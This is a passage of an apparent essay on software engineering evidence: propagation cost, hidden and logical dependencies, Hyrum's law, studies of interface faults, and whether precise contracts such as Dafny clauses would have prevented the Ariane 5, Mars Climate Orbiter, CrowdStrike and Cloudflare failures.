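MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, measured propagation cost in the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser, counting function calls between source files as dependencies. They first compared 1998 versions with nearly 1,700 files each. Linux had a propagation cost of about 5.2% and Mozilla about 17.4%, so a change to an average file could reach fewer than 90 files in Linux and about 290 in Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular. By the end of the year, its propagation cost was about 2.8%, lower than Linux's.

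Volunteers in many places had built Linux, while Mozilla began as a company's proprietary product. MacCormack and colleagues say their results are consistent with the view that the way people organise their work shapes the design they produce, though they call the study exploratory. The redesign is more useful to an overseer, because it shows that deliberate effort can cut these connections in an existing system by a factor of six.

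However, the measure can overstate or understate how far changes spread. A path shows only that a change could spread. When someone rewrites the body of `Charge` and keeps to a good contract, the order service needs no change, but the matrix still has a mark for that dependency. A matrix built from function calls also misses connections that don't appear as calls. Suppose the shop has the accounting tool that reads the payment service's database table directly. The tool calls none of the other four modules, so the five-module matrix has marks in 11 of its 25 cells after all paths are included. It should have 12, because the tool depends on the payment service, and this missing dependency is the one most likely to surprise somebody.

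### Dependencies that no call shows

*Finding Dependencies from Defect History* (Das, Czerwonka and Nagappan, 2009) describes Microsoft Windows as a system of more than 40 million lines of code on which six million applications ran. It lists unknown dependencies among the system's main problems, because neither examining the code nor watching it run finds all of them. As the title indicates, the researchers looked for dependencies in the record of past defects instead.

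Another way to find hidden dependencies is to look at which files programmers change together. If every change to one file comes with a change to another, the two probably depend on each other, even if neither calls the other. Researchers call this a logical dependency, as distinct from a syntactic dependency, which is a visible link such as a function call or a shared data item.

Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues (2009), in *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures*, tested whether syntactic dependencies, the kind that a matrix of calls records, or logical dependencies better predict the faults that customers report. They used data from two projects at two companies, covering a combined 154 developers and eight years of work. They also measured dependencies between people, such as those created when one developer passes work to another. All these dependencies were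 associated with more faults, but logical dependencies explained most of the variation in fault-proneness. Syntactic dependencies had less impact than the flow of work between developers.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a system from its declared connections, but it does not show that most dependencies are hidden. Files can also change together because of a link that a good interface states, and logical dependencies include these cases. If the shop adds a currency to `Charge`, for example, programmers have to change both the payment service and the order service, and the contract shows why. Logical dependencies can also be found only in software with a history of changes, so an overseer cannot use them to approve a system that an AI has just written.

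Parnas expected modular design to let separate groups work with little need to communicate. Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, studied two large projects, one of which produced embedded software for cars. That project had a mature, well-defined development process and about 7 million lines of code in 562 components, each belonging to a single team. Even so, 2,340 of its 4,170 completed change requests (56%) involved more than one team. Presumably most of these also crossed component boundaries.

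Cataldo and Herbsleb then compared the coordination each piece of work required with the coordination that took place. In both projects, larger gaps between the two were associated with significantly more failures. They also cite earlier research in which modular designs led teams to overestimate their independence, which caused more problems when the parts were integrated. They attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that modular design relies on settling interfaces early, while requirements emerge gradually and a new feature may create a dependency between previously independent modules.

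Some requirements, which programmers call crosscutting concerns, never fit inside one module. In *Do Crosscutting Concerns Cause Defects?* (2008), Marc Eaddy and colleagues examined three open-source programs, measuring how widely each requirement's code was scattered and counting the defects connected with it. In each program, the more scattered requirements had more defects, with a moderate to strong correlation. Size may explain part of this, since a bigger requirement needs more code, and more code can be scattered more widely and contain more mistakes.

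The shop's most important requirement, that a customer pay exactly once for each order that ships, is split across four contracts, each of which states only part of it. The client must not send an order twice when somebody double-clicks, the order service must not repeat a charge after a lost reply, and the payment service and the database must together record each charge once.

### Hyrum's law

The hidden dependencies described so far come from how designers divided the work. Others appear later, when users of a module rely on behaviour its author never promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer who made large-scale code changes at Google. He observed that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its contract promises.

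A common example is the hash table, a structure that stores items for quick retrieval. Its interface usually doesn't specify the order in which it lists them. If the order happens to stay the same from one run to the next, some programs will come to rely on it, and an improved hash table that changes the order will break them. The designers of the programming language Go made the order vary at random so that a program that relies on it fails early. In Python, dictionaries began to keep items in insertion order as a side effect of a faster design, and the next version of the language made that order part of the specification.

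Developers can extend the Eclipse programming environment with plug-ins. Eclipse's makers document and support its public interfaces, but warn that its internal ones, which have "internal" in their package names, may change or disappear without notice. Kawuma, Nabaasa and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Eclipse Stable Internal Interfaces*, cite an earlier finding that about 44% of 512 plug-ins used internal interfaces anyway. Developers said the public interfaces lacked functions they needed.

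The same research also shows that new releases of Eclipse caused compatibility failures in plug-ins that used internal interfaces, but not in those that used only public ones. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Hyrum's law, that even careful users eventually depend on behaviour the interface doesn't promise.

For many of the plug-ins that broke the rule, doing so probably caused no problems for years. Kawuma and colleagues had previously found 327,000 internal methods that stayed stable as Eclipse developed. In their 2022 study, they ran an automatic code checker on the classes containing such methods and found no "bugs" in 79.8% to 90.6% of the classes, depending on the releases compared. A bug here is a violation of one of 125 coding rules, not a failure that anyone experienced, so the figures are weak evidence of the internal code's reliability. The methods' stability is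 more informative, because a hidden dependency on code that rarely changes causes no trouble, and nobody has a reason to look for it until the code changes.

### What library upgrades break

Studies of library upgrades seem to offer a larger test. Many libraries follow semantic versioning, a convention in which the version number indicates whether an upgrade may break programs that use the library. Upgrading from 2.3.1 to a major release such as 3.0.0 may break them, but upgrading to a minor release such as 2.4.0 or a patch such as 2.3.2 should not.

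In *Semantic Versioning and Impact of Breaking Changes in the Maven Repository* (2017), Steven Raemaekers and colleagues checked this convention against seven years of releases in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries. About a third of all releases contained at least one breaking change. Minor releases broke compatibility about as often as major ones, so the version number was close to useless as a guarantee of compatibility.

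*Breaking Bad?* (2022), by Lina Ochoa and colleagues, repeated the earlier study and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Of nearly 120,000 upgrades, 83.4% kept to the convention, and compliance had improved over time. Most breaking changes affected code that none of the client programs in the study used, and only 7.9% of clients were affected. The two studies' headline figures measure different things, since the earlier one includes major releases, which are allowed to break compatibility. Still, the later study makes it hard to argue that libraries routinely violate the convention, although about one upgrade in six did.

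Neither study tests Hyrum's law, although people sometimes cite such figures in discussions of it. Both used tools that compare the declared interfaces of two versions and so detect operations that have been removed or now take different inputs. If a new version keeps every name and type but returns its results in a different order, these tools report that it is compatible. The researchers therefore counted only breaking changes that an overseer would see by reading the interfaces, and that a compiler would usually find first. Hyrum's law concerns the other breaking changes, for which there are many anecdotes but no comparable count.

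Proof offers some protection here that testing does not, because the proof of `PlaceOrder` can rely only on what the contract of `Charge` states. But it protects only the properties someone has proved. If the order service stops waiting for `Charge` after two seconds, and a new implementation of `Charge` takes three, the proof remains valid but the shop stops taking orders.

A test that runs the order service with the real payment service may pass because of behaviour the payment service's contract doesn't promise. Ordinary tests like this can miss the dependence until that behaviour changes. A better test replaces the payment service with a stand-in that behaves as awkwardly as the contract allows, for instance by listing past charges in a different order each time. This applies the idea behind Go's random ordering to a single module.

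### How much an interface reader can expect to see

No study gives the share of a system's dependencies that its interfaces state. Researchers would need a complete list of the dependencies to calculate it, and the experience with Windows suggests that nobody can compile one. The share also differs greatly between kinds of dependency.

An overseer can expect to see nearly all the declared operations and their input types, since the program will not compile without them. Contracts do not show when one module uses another's internal code, but a simple program can search for this, as researchers did with the Eclipse plug-ins. An overseer can see that a module relies on timing, ordering, shared tables or an informal division of responsibility only if somebody wrote it down. Results from Cataldo and colleagues suggest that visible calls account for the smaller part of the difference between fault-prone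 software and the rest. An overseer who has read every interface should therefore not assume that the unseen dependencies are few or minor.

Good design helps mainly by leaving fewer dependencies to find. The Mozilla redesign is the best evidence that it can do this on a large scale, but the study of it measured only calls, and there is no similar before-and-after figure for hidden dependencies. Designers can also make a hidden dependency explicit. In the shop, they could forbid direct access to the database table and give the accounting tool an operation in the payment service that returns the day's totals. The tool would then rely on a contract, and renaming a column would no longer break it. The measured propagation cost of the five modules would rise from 44% to 52%, because the matrix would now include the accounting tool's previously missed connection to the payment service and, through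 it, to the database. An overseer who judged the shop by that number would wrongly conclude that the repair had made the design worse.

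## What share of bugs lies between modules?

Nobody can list all of a system's dependencies, but developers keep records of the faults they fix. Those records can show whether a fault lay inside one module or between two, and researchers have used them since the 1980s to estimate how common interface faults are. The two best-known estimates are 39% and 68%.

Victor Basili and Barry Perricone published the lower figure in 1984, from a study of a medium-sized system during its development. Interface faults were the largest class they found. Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist put the share at 68% in a large real-time system, one that has to respond to events within fixed times. They reported early results in 1985 and the finished analysis in 1987, in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*.

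Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, gave a third figure, 49%, and described in detail how they got it. They examined one release of an AT&T system with at least a million lines of C code. For each design or coding fault that testers had exposed, they asked the developer responsible to choose one of 22 types, such as "low-level logic" or "unexpected dependencies". They then counted six of the types as implementation faults and the other 16 as interface faults. The interface faults were about as hard to find as the others but took longer to fix, and accounted for 56% of the estimated repair effort.

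These numbers are less reliable than they look. About a third of the questionnaires were never returned, the developers were recalling fixes from as long as nine months earlier, and AT&T's management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

### One bug under two definitions

All three studies use the same definition. An interface fault is one associated with "structures existing outside the module's local environment but which the module used". This covers much more than disagreements between modules about what passes between them. Suppose the shop's payment service contains these two lines:

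```
left := balance - amount;
SaveBalance(customer, balance);    // should save left
```

`SaveBalance` is a database operation that does what its contract promises. The programmer who wrote the payment service understood that contract but passed the wrong variable, so the customer gets the goods without paying.

Under the three studies' definition, this bug is an interface fault because the payment service uses the customer's record, which lies outside it. It would not be an interface fault under a definition that requires two modules to disagree. The difference matters to an overseer because checking the payment service alone would catch this bug, as long as the service's contract covers the stored balance, whereas two modules that disagree may each pass their own checks.

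Even with a fixed definition, someone has to classify each bug. A developer could reasonably have classified this bug on the questionnaire as "primitives misused", which Perry and Stieg count as an interface fault, or as "low-level logic", which they don't.

The 16 interface types in the published breakdown include race conditions (mistakes in coordinating access to shared data), error handling, resource allocation and several kinds of mistake with data structures, all of which can occur within a single module. Without these, and one minor type related to the tool that managed code changes, the interface share falls from 49% to 36%. Much of that 36% consists of unexpected dependencies and changes elsewhere that the developer didn't know about. Confusing interfaces, misused operations and broken rules of communication are the only types that directly concern what happens at a boundary, and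 they account for 14%.

### Why 39% and 68%?

Even with a shared definition, studies could easily get different results. The systems differed in size, and a larger system has more boundaries where something can go wrong. Basili and Perricone followed a system during its development, while the AT&T developers were adding to existing software, where it is easier to violate an assumption someone else made earlier. No study has separated these effects from differences in how people classified the faults.

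The interface share also depends on when record-keeping begins. AT&T tracked faults only from the testing phases onwards. By then, reviewers had read the code and developers had tested individual units, and nobody had recorded the faults they fixed. Such checks probably remove more internal faults than interface faults, and the 49% covers only the faults that were left. Better checks of single modules would raise the interface share of the remaining faults even if the number of interface faults stayed the same.

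Studies agree more about what causes interface faults than about what share of bugs they make up. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that testers found late in the development of two spacecraft, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz defined an interface fault as an incorrect interaction with another component of the system. The Morning Paper's summary (2017) reports that these faults came overwhelmingly from miscommunication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, and rarely from miscommunication within a team. In many cases nobody had documented the interface or the hardware's behaviour, or the people who knew about it had not told the programmers. Lutz recommended dividing responsibility for the parts of a system without dividing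 communication about the whole.

Perry and Stieg's results also suggest that missing information contributes to interface faults. Of the faults that developers blamed on incomplete or omitted requirements, 80% were interface faults, compared with about 45% of those they blamed on ambiguous requirements.

A 1991 study by Nakajo and Kume, summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), gives some support for contracts. Two of the four main error patterns it found were misunderstandings of a hardware or software interface. Structured analysis and design methods reduced these but not the other two, which were misconceptions about what the system or a module was supposed to do. The study covered only four products, but its results fit the idea that writing interfaces down helps prevent people from misunderstanding them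 and does little to correct mistaken ideas about what the software should do.

### Failures between cloud systems

The older studies concern programs that one organisation built, but much current software combines large systems that separate groups develop independently. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) studied failures between such systems. It used a far stricter definition than the older studies, counting only interaction failures, in which every module (here, a whole system) behaves correctly by its own specification and a discrepancy between the modules causes the failure.

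One study began with 55 public reports of incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services, and attributed 11 of them (20%) to interaction failures. Those 11 incidents lasted a median of 106 minutes, and eight also impaired other services. Providers tend to publish only their worst incidents, often with little detail, so 20% is not a reliable estimate of interaction failures' share of all cloud failures, let alone of all bugs.

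For a closer look, they turned to seven open-source systems that companies often run together. From 1,428 resolved problems whose title or summary named at least two of the systems, they sampled 360 at random and found 120 interaction failures. (That third of the sample is not a general rate either, because the search had already selected for problems involving several systems.) They divided the failures by what the systems were exchanging:

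- **Data, 61 failures (51%).** Spark, which processes data, required every file to have a size of zero or more. HDFS, which stores files, reported a size of −1 for compressed ones, so Spark's jobs failed.
- **Management, 39 failures (32%).** These involve configuration and monitoring. In 18 cases, one system silently ignored or overruled settings meant to govern how it worked with another.
- **Control, 20 failures (17%).** Flink, another data processor, asked the resource manager YARN for computing capacity and assumed that an answer would arrive within half a second. When YARN took longer, Flink asked again for everything outstanding and more, until it had made over 4,000 requests.

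The mix differs between samples and may have changed over time. In an older collection of problems from 2011 to 2014, mostly from systems in a single project, control accounted for 69% of 39 interaction failures.

An overseer would most like to know how many of the 120 failures crossed a documented interface, but Tang and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, so the published categories don't show this directly. Three categories, which make up 20% of the total, imply that no explicit rule covered the disputed point: unspoken conventions (9 failures), undefined values (7) and implicit rules for using an operation (8). Another 18 failures arose from wrong assumptions about a data operation, such as the assumption in Spark that the position numbers in a message stream always rise by one. If all 18 also lacked documentation, the share of failures without an explicit rule would be 35%.

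Documentation alone would not have shown how the interfaces behave. The researchers wrote data through the interfaces of Spark and the database system Hive and read it back, using 422 test values based on the published specifications. They found 15 discrepancies. For example, a decimal number with too many digits caused an error through one interface and became an empty value through another. Developers confirmed two of the discrepancies as bugs and pointed to settings that would resolve others. Both systems had extensive tests, but only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which run several parts together, involved other systems that Spark depends on.

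Two findings make the problem look more manageable. Of the 120 failures, 89 caused a crash or something similar, so a test that triggered the interaction would have exposed the problem without anyone specifying the correct output. That share may be high partly because quiet failures are easy to miss and so less likely to be reported. Of the 115 failures with a code fix, 68 were fixed in "connector" modules, which handle communication with another system and make up less than 5% of the code. A reviewer with limited time would do well to start with those modules.

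The repairs were often narrow. In 40% of the 115 cases, developers only added a check or better error handling. Spark's developers fixed the file-size problem by accepting −1, so any other program that reads compressed files from HDFS can still have the same problem.

More recent work has concentrated on finding failures between modules, and none of it seems to offer a new estimate of how common they are. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun (2024) argue that as developers split software into smaller services, each service becomes simpler while the interactions become more complex and varied. They also note that there are few formal descriptions of the interfaces between such systems. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) look for faults that spread from one component to another and keep reproducing themselves.

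### Does a fault inside a module show at its interface?

A fault inside one module can still harm others if it makes the module send wrong data across the interface. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues measured how often this happens by planting more than 10,000 faults in components of ten C and C++ programs. They ran the programs with and without each fault and compared all the data that the component's caller could see.

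Wrong data reached the interface in 31.8% of the experiments. In about another 25%, the program failed without any wrong data reaching the interface, for instance because the component crashed before it returned a result. The remaining 43% or so had no visible effect. Some of those changes may not have been faults at all, since two different pieces of code can do the same thing, while others might have caused trouble on a different input. (The 31.8% is not comparable with the 39% or 68%, because it counts the effects of internal faults and not disagreements between modules.)

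Tests at an interface can therefore miss many faults that the chosen inputs don't trigger. Proofs don't have this weakness.

When a component did let wrong data out, it gave no warning almost three times as often as it raised an exception or returned an error code. Most of the wrong values were also close to the right ones, so a caller that checked only whether a value looked plausible would often have accepted them. A postcondition like `left == balance - amount` rules out both small and large errors, whereas `0 <= left` rules out hardly any.

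An error code doesn't mean the data is intact either. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of three widely used libraries, found that when a faulty library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted data as well. In the shop, `Charge` would make the same mistake if it reported a failed payment but changed the balance anyway. The contract line `!ok ==> left == balance` is there to prevent this.

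These experiments support checking modules separately. Wrong data that leaves a module without a reported error may cause a failure far from its source, and it is easier to catch in the module that produced it. However, both studies planted faults inside components, so they don't cover cases where each component works as intended but is incompatible with another.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

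Data collected at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggest that software failures typically need only a few conditions. If they needed long chains of unusual circumstances, testing whole systems would be hopeless. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* brings together studies of medical devices, a web browser and server, a NASA database, network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The most conditions that any failure needed ranged from four to six across the studies. The faults had occurred naturally in all but the collision-avoidance study, where the researchers had planted them.

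A condition here means a particular value of an input or a setting. Suppose the shop miscalculates an order only when the customer pays in euros, uses a discount code and collects the parcel in person. That is a three-way interaction, even if the mistake is in one line of one module.

Twenty yes-or-no settings have 1,048,576 combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for every group of four settings, because each test includes 4,845 such groups. Kuhn concludes that testing all four-way to six-way combinations should find nearly all faults, but calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

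A failure triggered by a single condition can still involve several modules. The failure between Spark and HDFS needed just one unusual condition, a compressed file, but it took both systems to produce it. Kuhn's data therefore don't show that failures rarely involve several modules. They are better read as support for testing the assembled system, since a modest number of tests may trigger most of the failures that depend on inputs and settings.

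The method also works only for conditions that somebody has listed. Testers wouldn't think to vary a dependency they don't know about, and the order in which two services act may not be a setting they can vary. For example, two copies of the order service can charge Alice at the same moment even when the test inputs are ordinary.

### The studies side by side

Only the first three results in this table use the same measure.

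| Study | Software and sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone (1984) | Medium-sized system in development | Faults involving structures outside the module | 39% of faults |
| Perry and Evangelist (1985, 1987) | Large real-time system | The same | 68% of faults |
| Perry and Stieg | One release of an AT&T system, at least a million lines | The same | 49% of design and coding faults |
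| Nakajo and Kume (1991) | Four products | Misunderstandings of an interface | Two of the four main error patterns |
| Lutz | 209 safety-related errors in two spacecraft | Incorrect interactions with other components | Mostly caused by miscommunication between teams |
| Tang and colleagues | 55 cloud incidents | Failures in which each system meets its own specification | 20% of incidents |
| Tang and colleagues | 120 failures among seven open-source systems | The same | 51% data, 32% management, 17% control |
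| Natella and colleagues | Over 10,000 planted faults in ten programs | Wrong data visible to the caller | 31.8% of experiments |
| Kuhn | Failures in several kinds of software | Input and configuration values needed to cause a failure | At most four to six |

### What module checks would leave behind

Suppose a system contains 1,000 faults, and that module-by-module checking catches 95% of the internal faults and 20% of the interface faults. Both catch rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The two best-known interface shares then give these results:

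| Interface share | Internal faults left | Interface faults left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 31 of 610 | 312 of 390 | 343 |
| 68% | 16 of 320 | 544 of 680 | 560 |

In both cases, more than 90% of the remaining faults are interface faults, so perfect checking of internal faults would remove only another 31 in the first case and 16 in the second. To bring the total down to 100, the checks would have to catch 82% of the interface faults in the first case and 88% in the second.

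The 20% could be too low. A prover that checks every call against a precondition catches some interface faults automatically, as Dafny did when the order service tried to charge zero for free delivery. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Perry and Stieg, who asked developers what would have best prevented each fault. They chose formal interface specifications for 7.2% of all faults, which works out at about 11% of the interface faults. But they could name only one remedy per fault, so the figure is weak evidence of how many faults such specifications could have prevented. Their most common choice was an informal walk-through of how the parts of the application interact.

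Combining a broad definition with a low catch rate can also overstate how many bugs would be missed. The payment service's bug, saving the wrong variable, counts towards the 39% or the 68%, yet a good module check would catch it. With the same assumed catch rates, Perry and Stieg's 49% would leave 419 of 1,000 faults uncaught, their stricter count of 36% would leave 323, and their narrowest count of 14% would leave 157.

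But the catch rate for interface faults probably falls as the definition narrows, because module checks are worst at catching the faults that still qualify. By definition, they would catch none of the interaction failures that Tang and colleagues collected, since every system already met its own specification. Even if only 14% of the 1,000 faults were interface faults, catching none of them would leave about 185 faults in the system.

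## Would precise contracts have prevented known failures between modules?

Nobody has measured how many interface faults precise contracts would catch. But for a few well-known failures, investigators have identified the assumption that two modules failed to share, so one can write the missing contract clause and ask whether a machine could have enforced it before release. For Ariane 5, Mars Climate Orbiter, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, the answer depends largely on whether anyone had written the assumption down and, if so, when anyone checked it.

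### Ariane 5: old code on a faster rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation the rocket didn't need.

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one backup, which were computers that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Continuing to run it after liftoff had no purpose on Ariane 5, but on Ariane 4 it let the launch team quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989.

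The function calculated the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the rocket broke up.

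Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they wanted to limit the computer's workload to 80% and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The project's partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no data that would have exposed the problem.

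The missing clause is short. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```
newtype int16 = x: int | -32768 <= x < 32768

method ConvertBias(bias: real) returns (converted: int16)
  requires -32768.0 <= bias < 32768.0
{
  converted := bias.Floor as int16;
}
```

Without the `requires` line, Dafny rejects the conversion.

### Would the clause have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the Ariane 5 accident a "reuse specification error" and argued that a language with built-in contracts, such as Meyer's own Eiffel, would probably have prevented it. They said that an obscure part of a document stated the 16-bit limit but the code did not. They proposed a precondition that limited the horizontal bias to a stated maximum. They thought tests might have exposed a violation, but they put more weight on review, because any competent quality team would have checked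 that every call met the precondition.

The Inquiry Board's findings support their main point. The Board noted that the unit's specification listed none of the restrictions that came from how its software worked, and concluded that such a list would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

Garlington (1997), who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. Garlington argued that a review would have caught the error only if someone had written the clause correctly and the reviewers had the right expertise, read the code, examined this clause closely among many others, and knew Ariane 5's trajectory. The developers thought an overflow improbable, so they might never have written the clause. The unit's supplier was not responsible for the rocket as a whole and did not have the trajectory.

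Garlington also found mistakes in Jézéquel and Meyer's published clause. It checked a number that was already an integer, but the rocket's software failed while converting a number to an integer, before the check would have run. The clause also had no lower limit. A two-page magazine article may simplify its example, but these two experts knew exactly what had gone wrong and still didn't write a clause that would have caught it.

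Testing with the clause switched on would not have helped either, because Ariane 4 flight data would never have violated it (Garlington, first draft, 1997). A check during flight would not have helped, since the software did detect the error and responded by shutting down a working computer.

Garlington thought an ordinary test of the whole system would very likely have caught the fault. The fault occurred on a normal flight, and nobody could have missed the shutdown. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it replaced them with simulated ones, partly because the units "should be considered to be fully qualified at equipment level". Module-by-module checking relies on the same reasoning, which here helped persuade the project to drop the test that could have saved the rocket. The Board accepted the project's technical reasons but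 saw a definite risk in assuming that tests of the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5. Simulations run after the accident with the unit's software and the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

Jézéquel replied in a web post that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that programmers did need to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Dewar, a programmer whose comments appear on the same page, thought that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash.

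Garlington's argument about what the Ariane team would probably have done in the 1990s is the stronger one. But the dispute was about clauses that people write voluntarily and check by reading, and a proof checker removes some of Garlington's doubts. The checker rejects the conversion until someone supplies a limit on the horizontal bias, so no reviewer has to pick that limit out from thousands of others. Proving that the limit holds requires assuming a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight, and that assumption would appear in the unit's contract in terms a trajectory engineer could understand.

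Two of the doubts would remain. Someone would still have to compare the assumption with Ariane 5's trajectory, and a machine could do this only if the formal specification included the trajectory. The engineers could also have told the prover to assume that the horizontal bias was small enough, as they had already assumed on paper. Dafny has an `assume` statement for this, and an overseer who reads only interfaces would not see one inside a module's body. But machines can search for such statements, so an overseer can require that there be none.

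### Mars Climate Orbiter: the right clause, ignored

A written contract already covered the fault that destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. Ground software calculated the effect of each firing and wrote the result to a file, which the navigation software used to estimate the trajectory.

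According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated each thruster firing by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The navigators planned a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Later calculations put it at 57 kilometres, and engineers thought the spacecraft could survive no lower than 80.

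A checker could have enforced the clause only if the numbers had carried their units. Some programming tools attach units to numbers and reject code that mixes units. But here one program wrote the numbers to a file and another read them, and the number 1.0 alone doesn't show whether it is in pound-seconds or newton-seconds.

Even with units attached, the result would be right only if the thruster data was labelled correctly when it was first entered. If someone mistakenly labelled a figure in pounds as newtons, every later step could still pass a proof. No proof about the software can establish that a number correctly describes the physical thruster, so that assumption is part of the trusted base.

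Testing the ground program on one sample thruster firing with a known answer could have caught the mistake, but NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end. The spacecraft also made the same calculation correctly in metric units and sent the results to Earth. The navigators didn't learn this until long after launch, and the investigators thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

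### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

The failure that best supports the case for contracts is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to Windows computers on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor includes a driver that runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bad memory access can crash the whole computer. The company frequently updates the sensor with patterns to look for in the computer's activity.

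CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mismatch that entered the software in February 2024. A definitions file specified 21 input fields for a new type of pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because the last field of every pattern was a wildcard, which matches anything. One of the new patterns in July required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

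The tests had missed the mismatch because they also used a wildcard in the last field. The Content Validator, a separate program, checked the July update before release, but it relied on the definitions file, which specified 21 values, and did not check how many the sensor would supply. The update therefore met its written specification, and the sensor code already installed on customers' computers broke the contract. An overseer who checked only what had changed would have approved the update.

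The missing check is one line, `requires |inputs| == 21`, on the code that compares a pattern with its inputs. A prover would have rejected the call that supplied only 20. Catching the mismatch didn't require a prover. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike developed a check that compares the expected and supplied numbers of inputs when it builds the sensor, and put it into use eight days later. The check found no other pattern type with the same problem.

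In both the Mars Climate Orbiter and CrowdStrike failures, one side of an interface broke a written specification, but the remedies differ. Software can check the number of fields, the problem at CrowdStrike, without any information about what the fields mean. It can detect a wrong unit, the problem on Mars Climate Orbiter, only if a person has correctly recorded the unit of each number. An overseer should therefore ask which clauses a machine checks on both sides of the interface, and treat the others as documentation.

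### Cloudflare: a check that stopped the program

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic failed after the company changed the permissions on one of its databases. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the change made the database output duplicate entries into a "feature file" that Cloudflare's bot-management software uses to distinguish people from automated visitors. The file grew beyond a size limit in the software, and the software failed.

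The failure involved two assumptions, the first of which was in the query that produced the file. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) explains that the query selected a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. This worked while the account could see only one database with a table of that name. When new permissions revealed a second, the query returned columns from both. The query had a hidden dependency on the account's permissions, and neither the query nor the permission change looked wrong by itself.

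The second assumption was that the file would never contain more than 200 features. It normally contained about 60. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, put the faulty version at over 200, although Cloudflare's statement that the file doubled in size would suggest only about 120. Unlike CrowdStrike's sensor, the software did check the limit, but it was written as if the resulting error could not happen, so it stopped when the file exceeded the limit.

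A prover that requires a program never to stop this way would have rejected the code before release. The obvious repair is to add the precondition that the file contain at most 200 features, but then the program that generates the file would have to be proved to respect that limit. That program produces new data while the system is running, and its proof would need an assumption about what the database returns. A later change of permissions could make that assumption false without changing the verified code.

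A better contract also covers files that are too large:

```
method LoadFeatures(latest: seq<string>, current: seq<string>)
  returns (inUse: seq<string>)
  requires |current| <= 200
  ensures  |latest| <= 200 ==> inUse == latest
  ensures  |latest| >  200 ==> inUse == current
```

The software keeps its current file if the latest one is too large, so the generator no longer has to guarantee the latest file's size. Cloudflare later adopted a similar rule. Under that rule, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026), the system uses the old configuration when it cannot read the new one, and lets traffic through if there is no old one.

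The designers of Ariane 5, whose software also detected its error while running, had the same choice. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates. A run-time check needs a specified response to failure, and choosing that response requires knowledge of the whole system. Letting traffic through without a bot score may be acceptable for a website, but a payment service that approved every charge without checking the balance would be worse than one that stopped.

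Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the company had finished the work that would have prevented the November outage. InfoQ (2026) reports that the plan included validating the interface contracts between critical products. Cloudflare had earlier described another part of the plan, which was to release configuration changes in stages and automatically restore the previous version if something went wrong. CrowdStrike also added staged releases, so both companies evidently expected some faults to get past their new checks.

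### The limits of famous failures

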